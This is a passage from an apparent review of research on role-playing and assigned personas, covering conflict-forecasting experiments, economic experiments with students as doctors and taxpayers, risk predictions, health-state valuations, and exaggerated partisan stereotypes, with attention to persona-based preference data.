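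Acting added little in this case, because 68 percent of the people who only read the material also chose correctly. It added more in a dispute in which Dutch artists occupied a museum to demand financial support and the government gave in. Only 5 percent of readers predicted that outcome, compared with 4 of the 14 role-playing groups (29 percent), which is still a poor result. But 13 of the 14 groups chose the actual decision or one similar to it, so a minister who had watched them would have had some warning.

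Few people expect role-playing to be so accurate. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 40 percent for role-playing and 50 percent for game theorists. Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, once played the managers of competing generators. They ignored the results because the players' behavior conflicted so much with their own beliefs about the market, but one of the company's managers said the exercise had correctly predicted what happened.

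### Objections to the conflict studies

The journal that published Green's study also published commentaries on it. Erev, Roth, Slonim and Barron, and separately Goodwin, suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better than the ones Green had picked. Green (2005) responded in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict. Green also dropped a case about a drug company's board because the opposing side had not taken part in the role-play. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight remaining conflicts.

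| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a museum | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company tries to buy a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
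| Employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did better on the three new conflicts, at 39 percent, but the role-players reached 63 percent. Across all eight conflicts, the game theorists were no more accurate than students who only read the description. Green concedes that he has no evidence the experts built formal models, so the comparison tests the experts' forecasts rather than game theory itself. This matters less for whether role-players can stand in for real people than the gap between role-play (the last column) and unaided judgment, which appears in every row.

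Eight conflicts is a small sample, and researchers may have chosen cases with surprising endings, which would put anyone who judges by reading at a disadvantage. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) checked this with the original six conflicts. If the choice of surprising cases explained the result, role-playing should have helped mainly where readers did badly. It cut the error rate by 48 percent in the three conflicts that readers found easiest and by 50 percent in the three they found hardest. This is reassuring, but the test is weak because each group had only three conflicts.

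Another commentator, Bolton, argued that researchers need game theory to design a role-play, according to a student's blog post, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). Even if Bolton is right, good design alone can't explain why the players did better, because the game theorists worked from the same descriptions.

More worryingly, someone who knows how a dispute ended may describe it in a way that points to the ending. Green admits that for six of the eight conflicts, researchers drew up the list of possible decisions after the event. In the other two, the nurses' strike and the football dispute, the role-players still predicted the outcome better than the readers did. The football case is the least open to this problem, because Armstrong based the description on press reports from February 1982, before negotiations between the American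 league's players and the team owners had begun. Six of ten role-plays ended in a strike, while only 27 percent of readers predicted one. That July, a newspaper printed Armstrong's forecast of a strike, and the players later walked out.

Reviewers also worried that the people running the sessions expected role-playing to win and might have passed that expectation on to the participants. Armstrong replied that participants care more about looking good than about pleasing an experimenter, and that this would, if anything, have made the game theorists try harder, because Green was going to publish their names. That answers only part of the worry, because nearly all the evidence comes from two researchers who worked together. Armstrong and colleagues had collected the role-play data for four of Green's first six conflicts. Armstrong also told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal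 would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns. The best remedy would be for someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work, as Armstrong has called for.

Individual role-plays were wrong 38 percent of the time, but the most common decision across several groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' protest, where most groups had the government concede too little. More sessions would not have removed this error, because most groups shared it.

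### Interaction and incentives

Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011) tested whether role-players do well simply because they look at a conflict from the inside. Participants forecast the decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about the roles without acting them out. Twenty-seven naval postgraduate students, who counted as experts, were right 31 percent of the time, and 103 second-year students 33 percent. Chance was 28 percent. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, they were right 60 percent of the time.

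In an earlier test with a similar result, Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for the museum and supermarket cases and had them discuss the situation from the decision-makers' point of view. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had received no information about the roles. Extra time does not seem to help much either. Game theorists who spent more than 40 minutes on a forecast were right 40 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those who took up to 25 minutes.

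Armstrong's explanation is that acting produces the sequence of moves and replies. A person who predicts a negotiation by thinking has to guess the first offer, the reaction to it, the reaction to that, and so on, and the uncertainty grows at each step. Role players don't have to guess the other side's reactions because another player responds to them directly.

A study of juries by Kerr and colleagues (1977), which Armstrong describes, shows how much discussion can change a result. Some students believed their verdict would settle an actual case of misconduct at a university, while the mock jurors knew theirs would not count. Before deliberating, about half of the 117 mock jurors thought the defendant guilty. Yet no mock jury convicted, and only one of the 12 "real" juries did. If the initial majority had always prevailed, about half of the six-person juries would have convicted. The mock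 juries' verdicts therefore came close to the real result, which a survey of their members' initial opinions would have missed badly.

Incentives matter too. The drug company case that Green later dropped shows that being told to look after a company changes what people are willing to do. A panel of medical scientists had unanimously recommended taking Upjohn's drug Panalba off the market. Armstrong had 83 groups in 12 countries play the company's board. None withdrew the drug, and 76 percent chose to keep selling it and fight a ban, as Upjohn did. Of 71 people who said what they would do as individuals, with no role, only 2 percent chose this.

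The people playing directors also influenced one another's votes, even though no regulator was present. In a 1991 study by Brief and colleagues, 44 people played a director who could not attend the meeting and had to send in a vote, and 39 percent of them voted to withdraw the drug. When the participants met as boards, no board voted to withdraw it.

Game theorists did better on Panalba than the role-players, with 84 percent right. Green attributes this to the company behaving like the self-interested actor of economic theory and not having to bargain with anyone face to face. When interests alone decide the outcome, an expert can predict it without role-play. In the conflicts with two sides present, the same experts had the same information about everyone's interests but did little better than chance. A good role-play therefore seems to need both incentives and an exchange between the players.

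The advantage of interaction may disappear when there are too many sides. Starting in 1908, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict an American political party's presidential nominee, with players representing many states and interest groups. They named the right candidate 13 times out of 18. But in the 12 cases where there were also opinion polls, the conventions and the polls were each right 8 times.

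### From positions to identities

The conflict studies are the strongest evidence that role-players can reproduce what real people did. But their details suggest that a student who can play a union negotiator can't necessarily play a retired churchgoer.

It hardly mattered who played whom. In the steel company case, Green gave the chairman's part to "natural leaders" and the financial parts to people who were good with numbers in eight of the groups, and mostly assigned parts at random in the other nine. Five groups of each kind got the right answer. Armstrong also cites a review of political role-playing in which experts and novices produced similar results. This helps a forecaster who can't recruit generals or chief executives. But if almost anyone put in a position reaches the same decision, the decision comes from the position, whereas a researcher who assigns a demographic persona wants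 to learn about the person.

The negotiators also had opponents who punished mistakes. If a student plays a team owner too generously, the players' union will ask for more. Nobody corrects the crowdworker when she makes the churchgoer too stern. A partner acting out the scene with her may well share her stereotype and play along, as students in a mock prison might if they all expect guards to be brutal.

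Suppose the company told the role-player that the retiree has to sell her house by spring and can't accept less than a certain price. The role-player could probably bargain much as the real retiree would, but such a brief wouldn't tell her how the retiree feels about her grandson's living arrangements. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise*, imagining yourself in another person's place can even increase misunderstanding if you're mistaken about their circumstances.

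The standard of success also differs. Green scored a single joint decision, chosen from a list of three to six options. Two groups could argue in completely different ways, for reasons the real parties never had, and both be scored as correct because both ended in a strike. None of the conflict studies measured individual answers or their spread, which a dataset of preferences depends on.

Many assigned personas fall between a position and an identity. When students play doctors in an economic experiment, for example, the instructions can tell them what a treatment pays and how much it helps the patient, but cannot give them years of medical training.

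## Economic experiments that assign a profession, a taste or a circumstance

Economists can give a participant a preference, rather than ask her to imagine having it, by paying her according to what she achieves. Many economic experiments use this method, whereas the students in Green's conflict studies only read what their side stood to gain or lose. Smith (1976) set out the reasoning behind it, known as induced value theory, in *Experimental economics*.

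In an experimental market for a good that doesn't exist, a buyer might get a card promising her $10 from the experimenter for the first unit she brings back, $7 for the second and $4 for the third. A seller might get a card listing his costs as $3, $5 and $8. At a price of $6, the buyer wants two units, which earn her $4 and $1, and refuses a third because it would lose her $2. The seller also wants to trade two units, for profits of $3 and $1. Both can decide how much to trade from the amounts on their cards, without imagining how a merchant thinks.

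More generally, if the experimenter pays *R*(*q*) for *q* units and the price is *p*, the buyer earns *R*(*q*) − *pq*. She does best by buying until the next unit would bring in less than it costs. Because the experimenter writes the payments on each buyer's card, he knows how much each buyer should want at every price, which nobody can observe directly in a real market. Smith compares the card to shares, bonds and money, which also have value because of the rights they carry. Without the right to redeem her units, a participant would have no reason to buy them, just as an investor would have no reason to buy stock with no claim on the company.

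Thinking and bargaining take effort, which may not be worth a few cents to a participant. Some people enjoy winning for its own sake, and others care what their partner earns. The theory requires payments large enough to outweigh these motives. Otherwise, participants' own preferences will influence their choices along with the assigned ones.

When the payments work, the participant has incentives like a real trader's, but she doesn't gain a grain broker's contacts, habits or ability to spot a bluff. A more serious limit for persona research is that the experimenter must already know a preference to pay people for acting on it. The company from the opening example could give its crowdworker a dollar every time she chose a reply that mentioned prayer. She would soon choose like someone who cares about prayer, but the company wouldn't learn whether retired churchgoers choose that way.

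### Students as doctors

A profession is partly a set of incentives, so it should be one of the easier things to assign. Health economists have tested this with two common ways of paying doctors. Under fee-for-service, a doctor is paid for each service, which rewards providing too many. Under capitation, she gets a fixed sum per patient however many services she provides, which rewards providing too few.

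Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Using artefactual field and lab experiments*, had physicians, medical students and students of other subjects make a doctor's treatment decisions under these payment systems. Both groups of students responded in the same direction as the physicians, providing significantly more services under fee-for-service.

This is less surprising given how such experiments usually work. For each hypothetical patient, participants see how much they would earn and how much the patient would benefit from every possible number of services. Experimenters often convert the patient's benefit into a donation that pays for real people's treatment, so participants who ignore it reduce the amount donated. The table of payoffs supplies the medical knowledge, so nobody has to diagnose anything. Participants only have to choose between their own income and somebody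 else's health, and a history student faces that choice on much the same terms as a surgeon.

A health ministry choosing between payment systems may need only the direction of the effect, but to draw up a budget it also needs the size. Three significant effects in the same direction can differ a good deal in size. To use invented numbers, if physicians provided two extra services per patient under fee-for-service and students provided four, the effects would agree in direction, as Brosig-Koch and colleagues report, but the students' exaggeration ratio would be 2. A measured difference in size would also be hard to interpret, because the physicians took part in the field and the students in a laboratory.

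The physicians in such a study also couldn't use much of their experience. If training affects a doctor's decisions mainly by shaping what she notices in a patient, then telling every participant what the patient needs removes the main reason for doctors and students to decide differently.

### Students as taxpayers

Tax experiments allow a closer comparison because students and taxpayers can face identical rules. Participants earn some money, declare all or part of it, and risk an audit and a fine. Alm, Bloomquist and McKee (2015) found that students and non-students responded in largely the same way in identical experiments, and that behavior in the laboratory followed patterns seen in real tax decisions. In related work published on the US tax agency's website, Alm and colleagues report that students and non-students had almost identical distributions of individual compliance rates.

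According to Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2016), in *Do students behave like real taxpayers in the lab?*, the non-students in that comparison were university staff and faculty. Their employers report their income to the authorities, so they have little practice in deciding what to declare. Choo and colleagues recruited 200 British undergraduates, 200 employees whose employers withhold their tax, and 120 self-employed people who file their own returns.

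Each participant spent 15 rounds earning money by moving sliders on a screen to their midpoints, and after each round declared an income. In the basic version the chance of an audit was 20 percent. Anyone caught paid the missing tax and a fine of the same amount. Another version had the same payoffs but no mention of tax, audits or fines in the instructions. The table shows the average percentage of income that participants declared.

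| | Students | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions mention tax | 61 | 84 | 93 |
| Neutral instructions | 30 | 51 | 44 |

Anyone who cared only about money should have cheated. Each pound of unpaid tax saved a pound in the 80 percent of cases without an audit and cost an extra pound in the other 20 percent, an average gain of 60 pence. The self-employed still declared nearly everything. In a survey after the experiment, most gave answers suggesting they had carried their real-world habits of honesty into the task. Under the neutral instructions, their compliance was about half as high.

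Mentioning tax, audits and fines therefore had an effect beyond that of the payoffs, raising compliance by 49 percentage points among the self-employed and by 31 points among the students. The students had hardly ever paid income tax, but they had evidently absorbed some of the norm of paying it, since the effect on them was about two-thirds as large as on the self-employed. An experimenter who wants students to stand in for taxpayers can't make up the difference by adjusting the payments, at least not without knowing beforehand how strong the norm is.

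A government that tested higher fines only on students would also overestimate how much they raise compliance among employees. When Choo and colleagues doubled the fine and kept the chance of an audit at 20 percent, students' compliance rose from 61 to 79 percent, while employees' stayed about the same, at 84 and 81 percent. With a 40 percent chance of an audit, the higher fine added 20 percentage points among students and 9 among employees. At the lower fine, however, doubling the chance of an audit made no significant difference in any group.

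Some of the gap between the groups may come from how the study was run. The students took part in a laboratory, all the self-employed took part online, and non-students earned twice as much for the same number of points. The average student was 19 and the average self-employed participant was 49. Choo and colleagues argue that the greater anonymity online should, if anything, have made participants less honest. That is plausible, but it doesn't address age, and a 49-year-old may be more honest than a 19-year-old for reasons unrelated to filing tax returns.

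Choo and colleagues had expected the self-employed to comply less than employees, because a large Danish study had found almost no evasion among people whose income is reported by others and significantly more among people who report their own. In the experiment, the self-employed complied more. This may be because Britain differs from Denmark, or because self-employed people who sign up for market research are unusually dutiful. But real taxpayers may also behave better in an experiment than when they file their own tax returns. If so, members of the target group are a better benchmark than students, but still an imperfect one.

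### How often students and professionals differ

Reviews of the wider literature are fairly favorable to using students as subjects. Fréchette's handbook chapter *Laboratory experiments* (2015) compares professionals with students and concludes that tests of economic models give broadly similar results for both. Fréchette's *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (2014) extends the comparison to children, the elderly and animals, partly to find out which behavior people learn and whether experience can make them unlearn it. An article from the American Economic Association describes work by Snowberg and Yariv, who compared survey answers from about 90 percent of Caltech's students with those of other populations and judged the campus laboratory generally reliable for broad insights into behavior.

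An older, less favorable count by Gordon and colleagues in 1986 found strong divergences between students and non-students in 12 of 32 studies that had put both groups through identical experiments. Professionals can also be less rational than students. Haigh and List reported in 2005 that an excessive aversion to short-term losses, a well-known bias, was stronger in professional traders than in students.

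These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Someone testing a model wants to know whether people do what it predicts, and two groups can give the same answer even if their averages are far apart. That agreement doesn't help someone who wants to know how much tax British plumbers will declare. Also, in nearly all of these studies, the students made their own decisions under a professional's incentives, without being asked to imitate anybody. This is the purest form of the "acting in a position" task, and it provides little evidence of what students would do if told to decide as a typical doctor or plumber would.

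### Guessing what other people would risk

Tastes are harder to assign than incentives. An experimenter can assign participants values for an imaginary good, but can't pay a student to gamble like a retiree without already knowing how willing retirees are to gamble. If that is the question being studied, the student has to predict the answer. Economists and psychologists have studied such predictions with simple lotteries, for which real choices are easy to collect.

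Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, gave 99 University of Chicago students a series of choices between a sure sum, ranging from $400 to $1,600, and a coin flip for $2,000 or nothing. Students who turned down larger sure sums for the coin flip scored higher on risk seeking, on a scale from 1 to 8 with 4.5 as neutral. The students also predicted the choices of someone else in the United States, who they were told to assume was like most college students. They scored well below neutral themselves and predicted that the other person would take more risks. The same happened when the choices were about paying a fine.

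A stereotype of Americans as adventurous doesn't seem to explain the gap between self and others. In a second study, with 159 students in a dining hall, some participants were asked about other students on their own campus, and the gap was just as large without any mention of the United States. But it disappeared when participants had to look at whoever was sitting nearest and predict that person's choices, even though they were told not to talk to the person.

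Hsee and Weber propose that people dread or enjoy risk, and know their own feelings better than anyone else's. When they think about an abstract person they can't summon those feelings at full strength, so they drift toward what someone without feelings would do. In symbols,

predicted score = *w* × own score + (1 − *w*) × neutral score,

where *w* is smaller for an abstract target than for a visible one. If a student scores 3 and *w* is one-half, she predicts 3.75 for the average student. At *w* = 1 she simply predicts 3.

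In a third experiment, 141 students at Ohio State University could win $50 for a perfect set of predictions. Even with this incentive, they still wrongly expected the average student to take more risks than they did, but expected no such difference from the person in the next seat.

The formula predicts that where people love a risk, others should seem less bold, which the simpler idea that everyone thinks others are bolder does not predict. *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* reports four studies with this result. Participants expected risk-averse people to be less averse than they were, and risk-seeking people to be less keen. They got the direction of both preferences right but underestimated their strength, whereas a caricature of this kind of taste would exaggerate it.

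Looking at a neighbor seems to have improved predictions only by leading people to assume the neighbor would answer as they had. That gives the right average when both are students from the same dining hall, but it would give the wrong one if the neighbor were a retired churchgoer, unless the two happened to feel the same about risk. A detailed persona card may have a similar effect, because the more vivid the invented person is, the more easily the role-player attributes their own feelings to her.

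People rely mainly on stereotypes when they predict the behavior of a clearly different group, and these stereotypes are sometimes the reverse of the truth. In an earlier study that Hsee and Weber describe, both Americans and Chinese expected Americans to take more risks, but the Chinese participants took significantly more. A larger sample would not have corrected this error, because participants from both countries made it.

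The shared belief about men and women is more accurate. In Eckel and Grossman's (2008) *Forecasting Risk Attitudes*, each participant picked one of five gambles and then guessed what every other participant had picked, with payment for correct guesses. Two versions of the experiment were abstract, one with possible losses and one without, and the third was framed as an investment. Women chose significantly safer gambles than men in all three. Both sexes tended to predict this, and their average guesses reflected the actual average difference, so the exaggeration ratio must have been near 1.

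Yet only 27 percent of the guesses were right, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing at random among five gambles. The participants knew something about how women and men differ on average, which Cronbach called stereotype accuracy, but they had little of what he called differential accuracy, the ability to tell how one individual differs from another. Such guesses might be good enough for a company that wants to know whether women as a group prefer a cautious answer about investing. They are nearly worthless for making a chatbot suit one particular woman, and a label file that records each guess as the person's actual choice will be wrong in most rows.

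### Valuing an illness one doesn't have

Health economists regularly ask people to imagine themselves in circumstances they have never experienced, and public spending depends on the answers. To compare a drug that relieves pain with one that prolongs life, a health service needs a number for how good or bad life with a condition is. One way to get this number is the time trade-off, in which a participant imagines living ten years with the condition, then says how many years in full health would be equally good. If she says six, the condition has a value of 0.6, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. A treatment that raises a patient from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years is worth 0.2 × 10, or two "quality-adjusted" years of life.

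Many health agencies prefer to take these values from the general public, on the grounds that the public pays. Most respondents are therefore role-players of a sort, sincerely reporting how they think they would feel in a condition they don't have. Patients can answer the same question about the life they have. In 1978, Sackett and Torrance found that the public gave life on kidney dialysis a value of about 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it about 0.56. At those values, the public would give up about six of ten years to be rid of dialysis, and patients about four and a half.

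The dialysis gap is probably wider than most. Dolders and colleagues pooled the available comparisons in 2006 and found no significant difference between patients and the public, but a 2010 meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout found that patients gave higher values overall. Because conditions and ways of asking differ, a pooled average can hide large errors about particular illnesses.

Where patients do rate their lives more highly, one explanation is that they have adapted by finding new routines and pleasures and no longer comparing every day with the past, and that healthy people fail to foresee this. Another is that healthy people focus on the loss. When asked to imagine dialysis, they may think about needles and machines and forget that patients still see their grandchildren, watch television and eat dinner. A third is that the two groups have much the same feelings but use the rating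 scale differently, because someone who has been very ill has a different idea of what a bad day is.

Riis and colleagues (2005) provided some evidence that the adaptation is real. For a week, dialysis patients and matched healthy people carried handheld computers that prompted them at unpredictable moments to rate their mood. The patients were about as happy as the healthy participants, who had expected patients to be much less happy. This also makes it less likely that the third explanation is sufficient on its own, since people have less room to reinterpret a rating of their current mood than a rating of their life.

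To learn why healthy people misjudge life with a disability, Ubel and colleagues tried to correct each suspected mistake separately. People rated a disability as less bad after recalling how they had got over an upsetting event, but not after thinking about the parts of life the disability would leave untouched. This suggests that they overlook how people adapt, rather than that they focus too narrowly on the loss, although an exercise of a few minutes may be too weak to widen anyone's focus.

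People who have lived in a circumstance can still make this error after they leave it. Smith and colleagues (2006) compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients, many of whom had lived with a colostomy for months, gave life with one a lower value than the current patients did.

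It doesn't follow that agencies should use patients' values. Someone may report a good life partly because she has given up hoping for a better one, and a health service that relied on her answer might spend too little on curing her. But whose answers should count is a separate question from whether healthy people can reproduce patients' answers. The evidence is that healthy people who imagine an illness often answer differently from those who have it, and tend to be too gloomy about conditions people learn to live with. Someone who answers as a blind person or a widow is likely to describe the first week of blindness or widowhood, though most of the people she is playing are years past it.

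### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues have assigned participants to represent future generations, whom nobody can ask for their views. They do this in the hope that decisions about debt, water pipes or the climate will take more account of people who can't vote.

In a laboratory experiment by Kamijo and colleagues (2017), groups of three chose between two ways of sharing out money. One paid the group more but left less for later groups. In some groups, one member was assigned to speak for those later groups. Sixty percent of groups with such a representative chose the option that left more for later groups, compared with 28 percent of groups without one.

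The researchers also tried the idea in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, where residents discussed the town's long-term plans. Some took part as themselves and others as people living there in 2060, and the two groups then worked toward shared priorities.

The laboratory version does have a target group, the participants who play later. They play under known rules and are better off with more money, so a representative who asks for the sustainable option is asking for something they presumably want. The representative doesn't have to imagine their preferences, because the payments induce them. In Yahaba, a resident who speaks for 2060 has to decide what people will care about then, and might attribute her own wishes to them. The people of 2060 might be grateful for the forests, or they might wish that their grandparents had built more housing.

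Waiting until 2060 will allow only a partial check on the role-players' accuracy. A child who was ten when the discussions took place in 2015 will be 55 by then and could say whether the role-players understood her. But her preferences will partly reflect the town that the resulting decisions helped to shape. If the role-players persuaded Yahaba to keep its forests, she will have grown up among them and may value them for that reason.

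Researchers today can measure how the role affects the people in the room. By assigning representatives at random, they can find out whether a group with one makes different choices, whether its members argue differently, and whether the change outlasts the meeting. These findings are about present-day participants, and they can justify the procedure to anyone who already thinks that the present gives the future too little weight. But they can't show that a representative's demands match what future people want. Even the rise from 28 to 60 percent needs careful interpretation, because assigning a player to defend later groups makes it fairly plain which option that player is supposed to defend.

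## Surveys answered as a typical member of another group

When people answer a questionnaire as a liberal or conservative would, researchers can check their accuracy by giving the same questionnaire to real liberals and conservatives. They can't do this for the residents of Yahaba, who spoke for the people of 2060. Graham and colleagues compared role-played and real answers from 2,212 Americans who had volunteered through Project Implicit, a website for psychology studies.

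### One questionnaire, answered three ways

The questionnaire measures five moral concerns: harm (compassion for people who suffer), fairness (justice and rights), loyalty (standing by one's own group), authority (respect for leaders and traditions), and purity (disgust and the idea that the body is sacred). In earlier research, liberals cared more than conservatives about harm and fairness, and conservatives cared more about the other three.

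In one part, participants rated how relevant various considerations were to right and wrong, such as whether somebody did something disgusting. In the other, they rated their agreement with statements, such as that being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. Both parts used six-point scales. Each part had three versions, to be answered as oneself, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. Each participant received four of these six questionnaires at random, so everyone role-played at least twice.

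Graham and colleagues used four benchmarks. Two were the average partisans and the most extreme partisans among the volunteers. The other two were the same groups in a national telephone survey of 1,001 people, who had answered a shorter version of the questionnaire.

The table shows average scores from the relevance part, using the volunteers' own answers as the benchmark.

| Concern | Real liberals | Liberals as played | Real conservatives | Conservatives as played | Exaggeration ratio |
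|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.00 | 3.77 | 3.43 | 2.46 | 2.3 |
| Fairness | 3.78 | 3.87 | 3.11 | 2.29 | 2.4 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 2.53 | 2.72 | 3.12 | 4.9 |
| Authority | 2.44 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 3.41 | 2.4 |
| Purity | 2.33 | 2.06 | 3.02 | 3.38 | 1.9 |

The players got the direction of all five differences right but exaggerated every one. For harm, they portrayed a gap of 1.31 points when the real gap was 0.57, mostly because they placed conservatives almost a point too low. For loyalty, the portrayed gap was 4.9 times the real one, but that ratio is so large mainly because the real gap was only 0.12 points. In the part with statements, the portrayed gaps were 1.5 to 2.4 times the real ones.

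Across all ten scores, the portrayed gap averaged 1.34 points and the real gap 0.68, so the portrayed gap was about twice as large. The text of Graham and colleagues' paper gives averages of 1.41 and 0.57, a ratio of 2.5, but these don't match the ten differences in the paper's own table. The exaggeration also appeared when Graham and colleagues used the national survey as the benchmark.

### Who exaggerated most

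Liberal players portrayed gaps averaging 2.4 times the real ones, compared with 1.6 for conservative players and 1.4 for moderates. Liberals erred most about how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. On the relevance of harm, they placed the typical conservative 1.5 standard deviations too low. On the relevance of purity, however, conservative players portrayed a larger gap than liberals did.

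Conservative players portrayed the gap on the relevance of harm almost perfectly, at 0.58 points. But they placed both groups about half a standard deviation too low, and the two errors nearly canceled out when one group's score was subtracted from the other's. The exaggeration ratio alone doesn't show these errors.

The players also exaggerated their own side's views. Conservatives underestimated conservatives' concern with harm and fairness in every comparison. Liberals overestimated liberals' concern with harm and fairness on average, and underestimated their concern with loyalty, authority and purity. Graham and colleagues suspect that people can easily imagine members of their own side who are more extreme than themselves.

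Why liberals did worst is less clear. One explanation comes from moral foundations theory, the basis for the questionnaire. Liberals who feel no moral pull from loyalty, authority or purity may conclude that conservatives support certain policies because they don't care who gets hurt. That could explain liberals' errors about conservatives, but it doesn't readily explain why they exaggerated their own side too. Graham and colleagues raise another possibility, that conservatives who volunteer on such a website may live among liberals and know them unusually well.

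The average ratio also depends on the mix of players. More than half of the volunteers were liberals, and giving liberals, moderates and conservatives equal weight would lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.8. Role-played answers from a politically lopsided pool of crowdworkers should show a similar effect. Because the questionnaire records only numbers, it misses mistakes in reasoning or tone that an ideological Turing test can reveal. In that test, judges try to tell imitators' written answers from members' own.

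### What "typical" brings to mind

If players took "typical" to mean someone who follows the party line, the fairest comparison is with people at the far ends of the political scale. Even by that comparison, players exaggerated the difference between the two sides. People at the two ends differed by about 1.00 point on average, while players portrayed a gap of 1.34 points. The portrayed gap was larger on all ten scores, though sometimes only slightly.

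They may have imagined something more selective than a committed partisan, a person who combines all the traits that set the group apart. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, apply a formula for this idea. A trait *c* is stereotypical of a group *g* when the ratio

Pr(*c* | *g*) / Pr(*c* | not *g*)

is high, meaning that the trait is much more common inside the group than outside it. Suppose that 60 percent of retired churchgoers watch television every evening, and so do 60 percent of other people. The ratio is 1, and the habit tells nobody who is a churchgoer. Suppose also that 12 percent of churchgoers refuse to visit unmarried couples, compared with 3 percent of others. That ratio is 4, so refusing to visit becomes part of the picture, even though 88 percent of churchgoers would visit. Heterodox Academy describes the underlying habit as replacing a hard question with an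 easier one. Judging what is common in a group is hard, but what distinguishes it comes to mind quickly.

Ahler and Sood asked 1,000 Americans in 2015 what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to groups that people associate with that party.

| Group | Real percentage | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 23.9 | 41.9 |
| Democrats in a labor union | 10.5 | 39.3 |
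| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 8.7 | 28.7 |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3 | 31.7 |
| Republicans in the South | 35.7 | 40.4 |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34.3 | 41.6 |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21.3 | 39.1 |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 | 2.2 | 38.2 |

On average, people overestimated these shares by 342 percent, or by 157 percent without the estimates of how many Republicans are rich. People made bigger mistakes about the other party than about their own, but Democrats still overestimated the groups in their own party by 214 percent. For seven of the eight groups, the people who followed politics most closely made the largest errors, perhaps because they saw the most media portrayals of partisans. This might also help explain why the liberals did poorly on the moral questionnaire, if the liberals who volunteered followed politics more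 closely than the others.

Ahler and Sood also tested whether people were giving careless or spiteful answers. In an online experiment, some participants could earn five cents for every estimate within five points of the truth, on top of 25 cents for the whole survey. Their estimates were no more accurate than those of participants without the bonus. Reminding people how common each group was in the whole population didn't make their estimates more accurate either.

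### Are these errors about parties at all?

More recent research has cast doubt on what such estimates reveal. In the table, the real percentages range from 2 to 36, but the estimates all fall between 28 and 42. People seem to answer around a third almost regardless of the truth. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who are unsure of any group's size shift their answer toward what they expect group sizes to be in general, which leads them to overestimate small groups. In spring 2025, YouGov surveyed 3,906 Americans, who again greatly overestimated small groups. Weisberg, in *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, describes an earlier version of the theory and warns against reading racism or confusion into what may be an ordinary bias.

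Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that uncertainty is only part of the cause. When they showed people sets of faces that were 45 percent Black, the average estimate was above 50 percent. A pull toward the expected size of a minority can't produce an estimate above one half. People also overestimated a 25 percent White minority less than they overestimated a Black minority of the same size. Kardosh and Sklar conclude that people notice and remember minorities more, so the error begins before they are asked for an estimate. They accept that both mechanisms probably contribute.

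Some of Ahler and Sood's data also count against a purely general explanation. When participants had to divide a party into groups that added up to 100 percent, they estimated that 12 percent of Republicans were non-Christian or had no religion, while the real figure was 19 percent. A general tendency to overestimate small groups would have raised this estimate, but participants underestimated this group, which doesn't fit the party's image. However, only 51 people answered these questions about Republicans.

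A more serious problem is that people can overestimate a group's share of both parties without exaggerating the difference between them. Suppose people think 32 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans are gay, when the real figures are 6 and 2 percent. Both estimates are far too high, but the gap between the parties is correct. *Measuring Misperceptions* (2021) directly compared beliefs about Democrats, Republicans and the general public. People underestimated many of the demographic differences between the parties.

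This objection doesn't affect the moral questionnaire in the same way, because Graham and colleagues measured both groups on the same scale and compared the portrayed gap between them with the real one. If players had only been unsure and had given the same middling answer for both groups, they would have portrayed too small a gap. People seem to exaggerate moral differences between the two camps, but to be much less consistent about who belongs to them. A role-player with a political persona is probably most likely to caricature it when asked about values.

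People's idea of a typical group member also matters outside research. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020) trace part of Americans' hostility toward the other party to mistaken beliefs about its voters. In Ahler and Sood's experiments, people who learned the true make-up of the other party came to see its supporters as less extreme. Researchers could give role-players the same kind of information before they start. They could also ask for the average member's answer, or for the percentage of members who would choose each option. Raters who predict what another group finds offensive also need to know which members to have in mind.

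### Imagining another person's view, or asking about it

If the problem were laziness, telling role-players to put themselves in the other person's shoes might help, and most people expect it to. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described their experiments to 336 people beforehand, and 68 percent predicted that participants given such an instruction would be more accurate.

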